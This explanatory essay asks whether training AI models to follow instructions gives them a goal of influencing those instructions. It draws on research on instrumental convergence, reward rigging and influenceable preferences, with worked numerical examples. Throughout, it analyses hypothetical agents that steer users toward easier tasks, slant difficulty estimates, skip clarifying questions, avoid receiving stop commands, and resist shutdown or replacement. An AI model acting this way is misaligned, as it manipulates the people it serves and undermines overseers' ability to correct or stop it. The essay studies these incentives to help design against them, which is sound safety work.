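# Instruction-following as a goal in itself, and whether it gives an AI reasons to influence its instructions

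## What it means for following instructions to be a goal

A large language model is an AI system that responds to written requests with text and, increasingly, with actions such as editing files or running programs. Developers train these models to carry out whatever task they are given. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this training also gives a model a goal of its own, beyond those tasks, and about what such a goal would lead it to do.

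A coding agent is a language model with access to a programmer's files and tools. Suppose a programmer who runs an online shop asks one to find out why the shop sometimes charges customers twice. The fault occurs once in several thousand orders, the agent cannot reproduce it, and everything it has seen in the code so far suggests it will not find the cause. The agent could keep trying and report honestly that it got nowhere. It could also reply that faults this rare are seldom worth tracking down, and offer to build a button for refunding duplicate charges, which would take ten minutes. If the programmer agrees, the agent has an instruction it can carry out perfectly, but the shop will still sometimes charge customers twice.

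The agent could have made this suggestion without lying. Good engineers often talk clients into smaller jobs, and sometimes the refund button is the better plan. It matters whether the suggestion depends on the shop's interests or on the agent's chances of finishing. If it depends on the agent's chances, the agent's goal of completing instructions has influenced the instruction itself. The question is whether training an AI to follow instructions also gives it a reason to influence them.

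The answer matters for AI safety. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Seth Herd describes instruction-following as the main thing developers already aim for when they try to make AI safe. Herd expects them to rely on it for the first artificial general intelligence too, on the reasoning that the system will be safe because it will do what its makers say. That plan assumes that the instructions come from people.

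### The task and the level above it

A principal is a person or organization whose instructions an AI should follow. The programmer is one, and the company that built the agent is another. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. The coding agent opens the shop's payment logs for instrumental reasons, since nobody supposes that it cares about logs. ("Wants" is shorthand here for a pattern in how a system chooses among actions, and implies nothing about feelings.)

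The assigned goal is the one that a particular prompt gives a model, in this case to find the cause of the double charges. The completion drive is the trained disposition to carry out whatever task a prompt assigns. Calling it a drive leaves open whether it is a goal.

The completion drive is one level above the assigned goal. In the next conversation the same model may be translating a contract, and the double charges will no longer matter. The readiness to turn a prompt into a task and finish it remains, because training has fixed it in the model. The assigned goal could be written as "bring it about that the fault is found", and the higher goal as "whatever the instruction is, bring it about that it is fulfilled". The higher goal leaves the instruction unspecified, and the dispute is over whether an agent with that goal just waits for an instruction or has a stake in which one it gets.

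Some evidence suggests that models internally represent the goals they are assigned. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines models as they carry out a prompted goal, such as writing a sorting program, and finds components whose output represents the next sub-goal separately from the exact words that will express it. The same internal signal can trigger that step in a different programming language. This evidence concerns the specific goal in the prompt and leaves open whether anything inside the model represents the general goal of following whatever instructions it is given.

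### Instrumental convergence

The reason to care about the level above comes from an older argument, called instrumental convergence, which lets us predict an agent's behavior without knowing much about its goals. Some intermediate aims help with almost anything, so agents with very different terminal goals should tend to pursue them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He later gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess, which has a reason to stay on because it can't play when switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the general thesis that certain aims raise the chance of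 success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Popular versions of Bostrom's arguments tend to leave out his conditions. His argument that an agent will try to preserve itself assumes that its final goal extends some way into the future. His argument that an agent will protect its goals from change applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns.

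If finding the fault is the coding agent's terminal goal, Bostrom's argument gives it a reason to resist when the programmer tells it to drop the matter and work on something else. If its terminal goal is to complete whatever its principals currently ask, it can drop the fault without failing at its goal. It would then have reason to protect its own readiness to complete instructions, and perhaps a continued supply of instructions. Both readings fit most of the agent's everyday behavior, but they predict quite different problems.

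The strength of the convergence argument is contested. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) cites work by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found "grains of truth" in the thesis but thought it far too weak to make catastrophe the default outcome. It is safest to read the thesis as a conditional. If an agent chooses actions for their effect on a goal, and a certain kind of influence would serve that goal, the agent has some reason to seek that influence, though other considerations may outweigh it.

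### Does a prompted model have anything to protect?

Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind agents with a single persistent goal, a description that language models do not obviously fit. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a user supplies an objective in plain language, the model works out a plan, and surrounding software carries it out. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) criticizes current models for treating each turn of a conversation as a fresh problem and taking their objectives from the latest prompt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, see an advantage in a similar design, because people can read goals that the system stores as ordinary sentences.

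Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a similar view in its 2026 account of how models acquire their characters. The account compares a model that has just finished its first stage of training to an author, who must keep track of what each character in a story wants, though the wants belong to the characters.

One objection is that a model whose goals come from its prompt has no lasting goal, so it has nothing to protect from one conversation to the next and no reason to influence its future instructions.

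One answer is that the argument doesn't require a lasting goal. A model given any goal that is hard to achieve while switched off can work out, in each new conversation, that staying on would help. This is true, but the prompt that assigns the goal can also limit it, for example by saying that stopping on request comes first. If models reliably obey such instructions, much of the danger can be avoided by wording prompts carefully.

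The completion drive supports a more troubling answer, because it may be the lasting goal that, according to the objection, is missing. It is present in every conversation, and no prompt can simply override it, since prompts depend on it for their effect. An instruction to "stop when asked" works only on a system already disposed to follow instructions. The disposition also seems strong enough to cause trouble. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists explanations for recent bad behavior by models, such as resisting shutdown. One is that some of it happened in pursuit of completing the task itself.

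Still, a lasting disposition is not necessarily a goal. A pocket calculator works out whatever sum is typed into it, but has no preference about which sums people type. The completion drive would be a goal in the relevant sense only if the system compared possible actions by how much successful completion they lead to, including actions that change what it is asked to complete. Carlsmith draws a related distinction between motives that concern an AI's own actions and motives that concern long-term outcomes, and thinks safe instruction-following should rest mainly on motives about actions. "Do what you are asked" can be a rule of conduct, much as honesty is for a person who does not lie but feels no urge to maximize the number of true statements in the world. Such a rule gives an AI no reason to seek easier requests, though a goal of getting requests fulfilled might.

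Herd suggests that memory could move a model from treating instruction-following as a rule toward treating it as a goal. A system that reasons about how to interpret its own aims, and remembers its conclusions, is in effect changing those aims. If its alignment training had aimed only at instruction-following, Herd thinks the system would probably settle on that as a stable goal. If several aims compete, it is much harder to predict which goals the system will settle on.

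### How developers train models to follow instructions

The training shows that several aims do compete. OpenAI set the pattern with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced its InstructGPT models. It started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict how a text continues. People wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate them. The model then produced several answers to the same prompt, people ranked the answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI tuned the first model with reinforcement learning, which made it more likely to give the kinds of answers that the reward model scored highly. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people preferred the resulting models' answers to those of much larger models without this training.

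AI systems now do much of the rating. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a recipe in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores candidate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The new model is trained to prefer the answer with the highest average score over one of the lower-scoring answers.

For many tasks a fixed rule can replace the judge altogether. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, give the objective in simplified form as

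J(θ) = E[f(y, y*)]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, y for its answer to a prompt x, y* for the reference answer, and f for a program that checks the answer. E means the average over many prompts and answers. In mathematics, f may test whether two expressions are equivalent, and in coding it may run the model's program against tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of openly documented models, also uses this method for what it calls precise instruction following, where f checks for explicit requirements such as a word limit. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers who train models for agent work often skip the preference stage and go straight to checkable tasks. Automated tests may therefore shape a coding agent's behavior more than anyone's opinion of its answers does.

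In the simple version of this set-up, the developers choose the instruction x and the model controls only its response y, so the model gets no reward for persuading someone to give it an easier instruction. How far this holds in messier training is a main point of dispute.

Training also instills goals other than completing tasks. Herd counts roughly four objectives in current practice: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. More training on checkable tasks also doesn't clearly produce the power-seeking that the convergence argument suggests. Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 test prompts, on themes such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behavior, to 16 successive versions of one small Olmo 3 model. An AI judge found instrumental reasoning in 25% of answers after the model was trained to imitate examples, 46% early in the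 training on checkable tasks, and 12% at the end. A second AI judge agreed with the first only 69% of the time on average, and reasoning in a test answer is weak evidence about goals. Still, the late fall counts against the view that rewarding success must steadily increase power-seeking.

### Easier tasks, more tasks, and control over instructions

Writers on the subject suspect that the completion drive, if it is a goal, would favor three kinds of influence that are easy to confuse.

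An agent might steer people toward easier tasks, as with the refund button, because it is more likely to succeed at them. If completing more tasks serves its goal better, it might try to secure more of them by proposing follow-up work or making itself hard to replace. It might also seek control over who can give it instructions, which ones reach it, and whether anyone can retrain it to respond differently.

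These incentives can conflict. "Shut yourself down" is about the easiest instruction to follow. An agent that cared only about its success rate would not object to it and might even welcome it, while an agent that wanted to complete as many tasks as possible would have a reason to prevent anyone from giving it. Evidence that a model resists shutdown is therefore weak evidence about whether it would talk a programmer out of a hard job.

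A preference for certain tasks is also different, because a model could act on it without regard for its chances of completing the work. For example, Anthropic reported in a June 2026 system card, the document it publishes with a new model, that the model expressed a stronger preference for creative and narrative work than its earlier Opus 4.8 did.

The main positions differ over which of these incentives, if any, follow from the goal:

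- Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, holds that an AI choosing its actions to make fulfilled instructions as likely as possible has a reason to get easier ones from its users.
- Others say it depends on how far ahead the goal reaches, since an agent devoted to its current task has different reasons from one that looks to the next instruction or to all future ones.
- Skeptics reply that success means fulfilling the instruction actually given, so that swapping it for an easier one gains the agent nothing.
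- A position that starts from training asks what the process really rewards, and allows that the result may be something other than a completion goal, such as what Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, calls a fitness-seeker: an AI that wants to do well by the criteria that select AIs, such as reward or being deployed.
- The most hopeful position is that designers can shape the goal so that it leaves instructions alone, for instance by aiming at corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its principals correct, change or stop it, and to help them do so.

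## The case that an AI would steer people toward easier instructions

The argument comes from two pages on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In the broader one, *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI whose goal involves dealing with people has, by default, a reason to influence them. If it wants to improve its own abilities, it will want its programmers not to interfere. If developers have managed to make it take instructions, it will expect to succeed more often when the instructions are easier.

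The second page, *User maximization* (March 2016), traces the problem to a formula. Suppose designers tell an AI to choose the policy that makes it most likely to carry out its user's instructions. (A policy is an agent's complete way of behaving, including anything it says before the user has settled on a request.) If the instructions are "a variable inside the formula", as Yudkowsky puts it, the AI can raise its score by working better or by getting different instructions. If they are "a constant outside it", only better work will help. Designers who choose the first version have told the AI to seek easier instructions, even if they didn't mean to.

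With π for the policy and i for an instruction, the first version leaves the instruction open:

V_open(π) = Σ_i P(i | π) × P(success | i, π)

For each instruction the user might give, this multiplies the chance that the user gives it by the chance that the agent then succeeds, and adds up the results. The second version holds the instruction fixed at i₀, the one the user actually gave:

V_fixed(π) = P(success | i₀, π)

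The second formula omits P(i | π), the effect of the agent's behavior on what people ask for. The English sentence "do what the user asks" fits both formulas, and a designer could easily write it down without noticing the choice between them.

Yudkowsky offers no proof or experiment, but the narrow claim doesn't need one because anyone can check what the first formula rewards. It is much harder to tell whether any real system has a goal of that form.

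### An example with numbers

In this hypothetical example, an agent succeeds at a hard task 50% of the time and at an easy one 95% of the time. Users ask for the hard task 80% of the time if the agent doesn't influence them. The agent can persuade them to ask for it only 30% of the time, but doing so lowers its success rate on either task by two percentage points.

| | Leave the request alone | Steer |
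|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user asks for the hard task | 80% | 30% |
| Success on the hard task | 50% | 48% |
| Success on the easy task | 95% | 93% |
| Expected success, instruction left open | 0.59 | 0.795 |
| Expected success, instruction held fixed at the hard task | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The open formula gives 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59 for leaving the request alone and 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.93 = 0.795 for steering. An agent that maximizes this score will steer, even though steering makes it worse at both tasks. If its goal holds the hard instruction fixed, steering lowers its score from 0.50 to 0.48.

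Users may not be pleased with the higher success rate, because steering reduces the share of all conversations that end with the hard task done from 40% to about 14%.

Steering moves half of all requests from a task with a 50% success rate to one with a 95% success rate. This gains the agent an average of 22.5 points per task, while the effort of steering loses it two, so steering would remain worthwhile until that loss reached 22.5 points. If the agent improved until it succeeded at the hard task 92% of the time, moving half the requests would gain only 1.5 points, and steering would no longer be worthwhile. Greater ability therefore weakens the incentive, at least until people respond by asking for harder things.

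### Accepting a loss on every task

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) found that an agent can make itself worse at everything in a much more general setting too, so the behavior is not just a quirk of the chosen numbers. They study agents that must learn their reward function (the rule that scores their behavior) while already trying to score well by it.

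Their running example is a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1, so the child asks the mother. The researchers then add a one-point penalty for asking the mother, whichever career the child is aiming for. The child still asks her, because 9 points is more than 1. But whether the child is scored as a banker or as a doctor, asking the father would have earned more points.

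Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with. They value a policy by weighting each reward function by the chance that the policy leads to it. This is the open formula with reward functions in place of instructions. They prove that for any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabeled so that the agent's best policy by this measure is certain to do worse than some other policy according to every reward function.

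The agent doesn't have to persuade anybody, because it can avoid asking. In one simulation on a small grid, an agent could ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Both would have said doctor, and the agent learned never to ask. Until it asked, it counted half the value of each career, so it went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by that count, but −0.1 by the standard for a doctor, which either parent would have given it. A coding agent could similarly skip a clarifying question when it expects the answer to make the job harder.

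In a subtler case, a coin decides whether the agent plays white or black in a chess game, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to receive the opposite goal, and it does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The goal is still a white win half the time and a black win half the time, so counting how often the agent receives each one would not reveal the change. Likewise, an AI might leave the overall mix of hard and easy requests unchanged but arrange for each to arrive when it is most convenient.

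Holding the instruction fixed avoids this problem, but someone has to specify when it becomes fixed. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximize the reward described in an envelope. The agent can only read a description that someone wrote an hour ago, but it can write its own if the description won't be written until an hour from now. They propose asking instead for whatever someone would have written if the agent had never been turned on, since nothing the agent does can affect that. An agent that aims to fulfill "whatever instruction I end up with", and starts acting before it has one, is in effect using the open formula.

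Armstrong and colleagues think that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Most assistants roughly fit this description, because people correct and redirect them as they work. This makes it hard to remove the incentive just by wording the goal well.

### Tracing the incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show in *Agent Incentives* how to look for incentives like this before anyone builds the system. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decision and its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if choosing its decision's influence on X, separately from the decision's other effects, would change its expected utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive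 exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility.

One example is a system that recommends posts. Posts affect a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so a recommender that maximizes clicks may have a reason to change opinions. A more emotional user, for instance, may be easier to predict. Stuart Russell made an informal version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible*. The forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes the passage and calls his claim "pretty bold and surprising". That caution is reasonable, because a diagram can show that a recommender might gain from changing its users, but it takes data to show that recommenders do change them.

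When an AI takes instructions, what it says affects the instruction it gets, which in turn affects whether it succeeds. In the invented example, suppose the agent steers and incurs the penalty for steering, but users still ask for the hard task 80% of the time. Expected success is then 0.57. With the instructions that steering actually brings, it is 0.795. The difference of 22.5 percentage points is the part of the agent's success that depends on influencing the instruction.

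Everitt and colleagues remove the recommender's incentive to change the user's opinions by changing its reward. A separate model of the original user predicts which posts that user would click on, and the recommender is rewarded based on those predictions. Its posts may still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect its score. Similarly, if an AI is scored against a fixed instruction, getting the user to change the instruction doesn't affect its score.

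The method can't measure how strong an incentive is, as its authors acknowledge. If an agent were equally good at hard and easy tasks, the chain would still appear in the diagram, even though the agent would gain nothing by steering people toward easy ones.

Removing an AI's incentive to influence its instructions also doesn't remove the influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, score each action as if certain sensitive facts, such as a user's preferences, had developed as they would by default. In their simplest test, an agent can reach an ice cream before it melts only by pushing someone off the path into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while theirs takes the longer route but will use the short path if the person falls in by accident. An AI built this way would not talk a programmer out of a hard job, but it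 would accept an easier one if the programmer thought of it alone.

They also simulated a recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Their method slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Yet preferences drifted even when the system chose articles at random. People who use an AI for work could drift in a similar way. An agent that fails at hard tasks and honestly reports its failures will teach its users to ask for easier ones, even if it has no interest in what they ask. Requests getting easier is therefore weak evidence that an AI has been steering its users.

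### When the person changes too

In these examples, the agent can change the instruction but not the person's standards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the standards change as well. Their model gives the person a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, and the AI can alter it. Designers then have to decide which version of the person does the evaluating. Two of the options are:

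U_real-time = Σ_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ_t)

U_initial = Σ_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ_0)

Here R is the person's rating, s_t the situation at step t and a_t the AI's action. The first option uses the person's view at each moment, and the second uses their view at the start.

The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI leaves him alone, he gives it 10 points per step. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he takes off 100 points the first time but becomes a believer, and then gives it 100 points each time it shows him more. Over two steps, converting Bob earns nothing, while leaving him alone earns 20 points. Over three steps, converting him earns 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. An AI that maximizes real-time reward will therefore convert him whenever it has at least three steps. It resembles an AI with an open instruction, because both gain by making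 the person easier to satisfy.

The initial-reward option is closer to holding the instruction fixed, and it removes the reason to convert Bob. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI first interacts with him, the AI will try to keep him believing and will draw him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet but who will hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

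The same thing could happen with instructions. An agent whose goal is fixed on finding the fault in the online shop has no reason to suggest easier work, such as adding a refund button. But if the programmer loses interest in the fault, the agent has a reason to argue for continuing, and perhaps to exaggerate the fault's urgency, so the programmer may have trouble withdrawing the instruction.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives of this kind. Each one either rewarded undesirable influence in some example or was so cautious that an AI optimizing it would often do nothing. Their examples are toy problems built to prove that these failures are possible, so they provide little evidence about how common the failures would be in practice.

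### Where advice becomes manipulation

The mildest form of steering is honest advice about what is feasible, such as telling the programmer that the agent has an even chance of finding the fault but could certainly build the refund button. The open formula gives the agent a reason to offer this advice, but so does ordinary helpfulness, so observers learn nothing about the agent's goal from it.

The agent could go further by slanting its account of the difficulty. It might say the chance of finding the fault is one in five when its own estimate is one in two. It could also get the same result without saying anything false, by describing three similar faults that nobody found and leaving out the three that somebody did.

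The agent might instead lower the programmer's standards by persuading them that a plausible guess satisfies the request to find the cause. This works even if the wording of the instruction is fixed, so to prevent it, designers would also have to fix the standard for judging success.

An AI could also make its instructions easier by changing what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues give an example from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, in which a robot helps a human player who likes delivering soups but comes to enjoy whichever job they do most. Each soup takes three onions, so a player who enjoys handling onions is easier to please. The robot could block the plates until the player gives up and carries onions, and the player would eventually come to prefer that job. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference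 laundering" for a long-term version of this, in which a system gradually shifts what its users want toward its own objectives and then appears to serve their wishes.

Finally, an agent could control who gives the instructions, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind. It might send its questions to the manager who always says yes, as the child in the career example asks the parent who will give the convenient answer. Some cases are harmless, such as asking whichever colleague is online, but others would let an AI decide who has authority over it.

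Advice becomes manipulation when the agent's own chance of success slants what it says in a way the user would object to if they knew. One possible check is to ask the agent to estimate a job's difficulty twice, once when it will do the work itself and once when an equally capable agent will. If it rates a hard job as harder when it has to do the work itself, its stake in the answer has affected its advice.

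Some researchers would judge whether influence is acceptable by its amount. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one limit on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in total and another on how far it may shift them in a single step. Both are measured against how those preferences would change under a baseline policy. Such limits could catch an AI that was slowly teaching people to want less. They would be much worse at catching a slanted estimate, which can change an important decision while barely changing the person's preferences. They could also penalize an AI for telling someone startling but true news.

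Carroll and colleagues suggest a test based on consent. Influence is acceptable if every version of the person that could result would prefer the AI's policy to the AI doing nothing. The refund suggestion would pass if the programmer would judge themselves better off both before hearing the case for it and after being won over. In several of their examples, only doing nothing passes the test.

They also show why no formula based only on people's ratings can determine which influence is acceptable. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, but she is glad of the nudges once she is exercising. Her ratings follow exactly the same pattern as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudges but object to Bob's conversion, because of facts about exercise and conspiracy theories that the ratings leave out.

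### What the argument assumes

Yudkowsky's claim holds "by default", unless designers do something to prevent it, and it rests on at least three assumptions.

The first assumption is that the AI treats instruction-following as a goal about outcomes rather than a rule of conduct, and values success on an easier instruction as much as success on the original. This assumption is the most open to doubt. The formal work doesn't support it, because Armstrong, Everitt and Carroll each start with an agent that maximizes a stated quantity and work out what follows.

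The second is foresight. The agent has to predict that what it says now will affect what the user asks for next. For the refund button, that means looking one reply ahead, which a system that can plan a software project should be able to do. Slower kinds of influence require looking further ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of problems, that if an AI can make a permanent change in a person that raises its average real-time reward, then with a long enough horizon its best policy is to make the change.

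Planning further ahead can also discourage steering. In another of their examples, a recommender that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because it earns more immediately. One that looks further ahead accounts for disappointed users rating everything lower, and it mostly stops choosing clickbait. Similarly, the programmer who accepts the refund button may trust the agent less in a month, when customers are still complaining about double charges. That matters to the agent only if its goal extends to later tasks.

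The third assumption is that the agent has some way to influence the people who instruct it. An agent that can only complete a finished work order or fail has almost no way to do this, but asking questions, proposing plans and reporting progress all provide opportunities, and these are the features that make an assistant useful. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns that a model that knows a person's values and vulnerabilities could work out which arguments that person would find hardest to resist. This is a forecast, and the paper itself argues for learning individual preferences.

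Users also hand over influence voluntarily, for example by asking a model to make a value judgment for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during training, would discourage assistants from accepting that influence. The researchers prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 to behave in disempowering ways, such as simply making the judgment, and then checked which of its answers the preference model favored. The preference model did not strongly favor the disempowering answers, but it sometimes scored them above better ones. The researchers concluded that standard training with such a model may not reliably reduce disempowering behavior.

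## Whether the goal covers the current task, the next one or all future ones

Yudkowsky's formula scores an agent on one instruction it hasn't received yet. A working assistant gets thousands of instructions, and "complete what you are asked" doesn't specify which of them count or how to add up the results. Depending on those details, an agent with this goal may want more work or none. So no single version of the goal leads an agent to do all three of the following: steer people toward easier tasks, secure more tasks and control which instructions arrive.

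### The last instruction and the next one

Instruction-following appeals to developers because an AI whose main goal is to do what its principal says should also stop when the principal tells it to. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd objects that current training teaches a model to fulfill the last instruction it received. If that instruction was to fetch coffee, a shutdown or a new instruction to do something else would keep the model from fetching it. A capable AI that puts the coffee first therefore has a reason to prevent both.

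The argument depends on the gap between when a command is sent and when the AI receives it. Once the AI receives "stop", that becomes its latest instruction, and the AI will follow it as faithfully as it was following the one about coffee. Herd grants this, so the danger is that the AI will avoid receiving the command. A coding agent with this goal could do that simply by putting off reading its messages until it had found the fault in the online shop.

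A commenter on Herd's post replies that a good instruction-follower does what its principal means, and that every instruction implicitly includes "stop if I ask you to". An AI that resisted being stopped would then be failing at the task it was trying to protect. People who ask for coffee do seem to mean this. But the AI has to be trained to treat the implicit condition as part of the task, and it gets little practice from ordinary tasks, in which nobody says stop. Herd answers that an AI would need a perfect understanding of someone's values to know perfectly what they mean, though an AI that can ask for clarification may need less.

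Herd proposes making the AI care most about the next instruction. Training for that looks difficult, so developers might just add a standing order to every request, telling the AI to put accepting and following future commands ahead of the current task. The AI then has no reason to put fetching the coffee ahead of a new instruction. But it can follow a future command only if it is still running when the command comes, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. It also needs somebody to give the command. Herd mentions in passing that the standing order might need careful wording to prevent the AI from coercing its principal into giving instructions. Milder ways of securing more tasks, such as ending every progress report with suggestions for follow-up work, would be harder to notice.

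"The next instruction" could mean only the one after the current one, or whichever comes next at any given time. If an AI wanted only to fulfill the one instruction after the current one, and that instruction was "shut down", it could achieve everything it wanted by shutting down. Herd's conclusion requires a goal that makes the AI care more about the following instruction as soon as one arrives. The proposed wording has that effect because it refers to future commands in the plural. Training that rewarded a model for accepting a single change of plan might not produce such a goal.

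One could settle for an AI that does everything people tell it except shut down. Herd guesses that developers would want the shutdown option anyway, and so arrives at a ranked list of standing instructions:

1. Shut down if instructed to, and perhaps also if the principal would probably want it or has gone missing.
2. Remain open to future instructions from the principal.
3. Follow the last instruction received.

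Herd writes that this "feels uncomfortably like a clumsy hack", but current language models handle several ranked goals fairly well, so developers might try it. Herd still thinks instruction-following may be the best realistic option, partly because, as *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues, it doesn't require anyone to specify human values precisely.

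Besides being clumsy, the list can give an AI a reason to prevent shutdown orders. Its top goal is conditional, so the AI meets it either by shutting down when told to or by never being told to. The lower goals break the tie, and both favor staying on. An AI that chooses its actions for their results will obey a shutdown order without hesitation, but it will have some reason to keep its principal from wanting to give one, for instance by playing down a mistake. The clause about what the principal would probably want helps, because an AI that has made a serious mistake can often guess that its principal would want it off. The clause doesn't help much if the AI can change what the principal would want.

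### Four ways to keep score

An AI that cares about all its future instructions needs some way to combine them. Philosophers have a similar problem when they say that a person's life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, because people have many desires and keep acquiring new ones. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, sets out four ways to add desires up. With D for the strength of a desire and S for how far it is satisfied, from 0 to 1, they are:

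Total = Σ D × S

Share = (Σ D × S) / (Σ D)

Balance = Σ D × S − Σ D × (1 − S)

Frustrations only = −Σ D × (1 − S)

Each rule becomes a possible completion goal if we replace desires with instructions, weight every instruction equally, and let S be the agent's chance of success. In the earlier hypothetical example, an agent that did not influence its users' requests got a mix of easy and hard tasks and succeeded at 59% of them. Suppose it now expects ten tasks from that mix and could get ten more, either all hard (50% success) or all easy (95% success).

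| | No tasks | Ten usual tasks | Ten usual and ten hard | Ten usual and ten easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 0 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 15.4 |
| Success rate | undefined | 59% | 54.5% | 77% |
| Successes minus failures | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Expected failures | 0 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 4.6 |

An agent that maximizes its number of successes wants the ten hard tasks, because they raise its expected total from 5.9 to 10.9. An agent that maximizes its success rate doesn't want them, because they lower the rate to 54.5%. An agent that maximizes successes minus failures is indifferent, because each hard task is as likely to fail as to succeed. An agent that only tries to avoid failures would turn down the easy tasks as well as the hard ones. It would prefer to have no tasks at all, because it expects 4.1 failures from the usual ten.

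An agent that maximizes its number of successes gains from any extra task it has some chance of completing. An agent that maximizes its success rate gains only from tasks that are easier than its average. If it instead maximizes successes minus failures, it gains from tasks with better than even odds of success. An agent that only tries to minimize failures never gains from an extra task, and loses nothing only if success is certain.

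Replacing a hard task with an easy one, however, improves all four scores even if the number of tasks stays the same. An agent's reason to steer people toward easier tasks therefore depends on whether its goal leaves open what the instruction will be, while its reason to seek more work depends on how its success is scored. A designer could remove one of these incentives without affecting the other.

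Whether an agent obeys a shutdown instruction also depends on how its results are scored. Suppose someone tells the agent to shut down, which it can certainly do, and that shutting down cancels any unfinished work. Refusing counts as one failure, and the agent then continues with further tasks from the usual mix. The success-counter gets 1 for obeying, or 0.59 for each further task if it refuses, so it obeys if it expects only one more task but refuses if it expects two. The agent that subtracts failures gets 1 for obeying. If it refuses, it loses 1 and gains an average of 0.18 from each further task, so it refuses only if it expects at least twelve. An assistant that expects thousands of requests would refuse under either of these scoring rules. The other two agents obey however much work lies ahead, because obeying gives them a perfect success rate and no failures.

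These calculations leave out any effect a refusal has on later work. That favors refusing, since people who catch an AI ignoring a shutdown order may well stop using it.

The agents that obey also have problems. Hemmerich describes Anna, who is depressed and has lost every desire except to lie in bed all day, which she does. If well-being is the share of desires that a person satisfies, nobody could be better off than Anna. Similarly, an agent that maximizes its success rate has a perfect rate once it has done one easy job, so it has no reason to accept another that it might fail.

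The failure-minder resembles Beth, another of Hemmerich's examples. Beth is in prison and badly wants to be free. She could probably escape through a tunnel, or take a pill certain to remove her desire for freedom. If only frustrated desires matter, she should take the pill, since the tunnel might fail. The equivalent for an AI is to get the instruction withdrawn. A coding agent of this kind would try to talk the programmer out of looking for the double-charging fault, and it wouldn't need to offer the refund button in exchange. A commenter on Herd's post imagines an AI that responds to a request for coffee by reorganizing the person's life so that they sleep better and no longer want any.

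It is also unclear what counts as one instruction. Desires at least have strengths, even if they can only be measured roughly, but "rename these forty files" could be one task or forty. An agent that maximizes its number of successes could raise its score by splitting tasks into pieces, and one that maximizes its success rate could do so by adding trivial tasks. Hemmerich finds the same flaw in theories of well-being. All of the rules except the one that counts only frustrations imply that an adult becomes better off by forming the desire to live past the age of five. Similarly, ten instructions as trivial as "leave this file as it is" would raise the agent's success rate from 59% to 79.5%, as much as steering did in the earlier example.

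Finally, it matters whose successes count. Suppose a developer plans to replace the agent with a newer model that would succeed at 90% of the same tasks. Over ten tasks, an agent that counts only its own successes loses 5.9 by the change. If it wants people's instructions fulfilled by whatever system does the work, the change gains it 3.1, and it has a reason to help. Making itself hard to replace serves the agent only if its goal is about its own record. (An AI that wants to be deployed would also resist replacement, but it would value tasks as a way of staying in use.)

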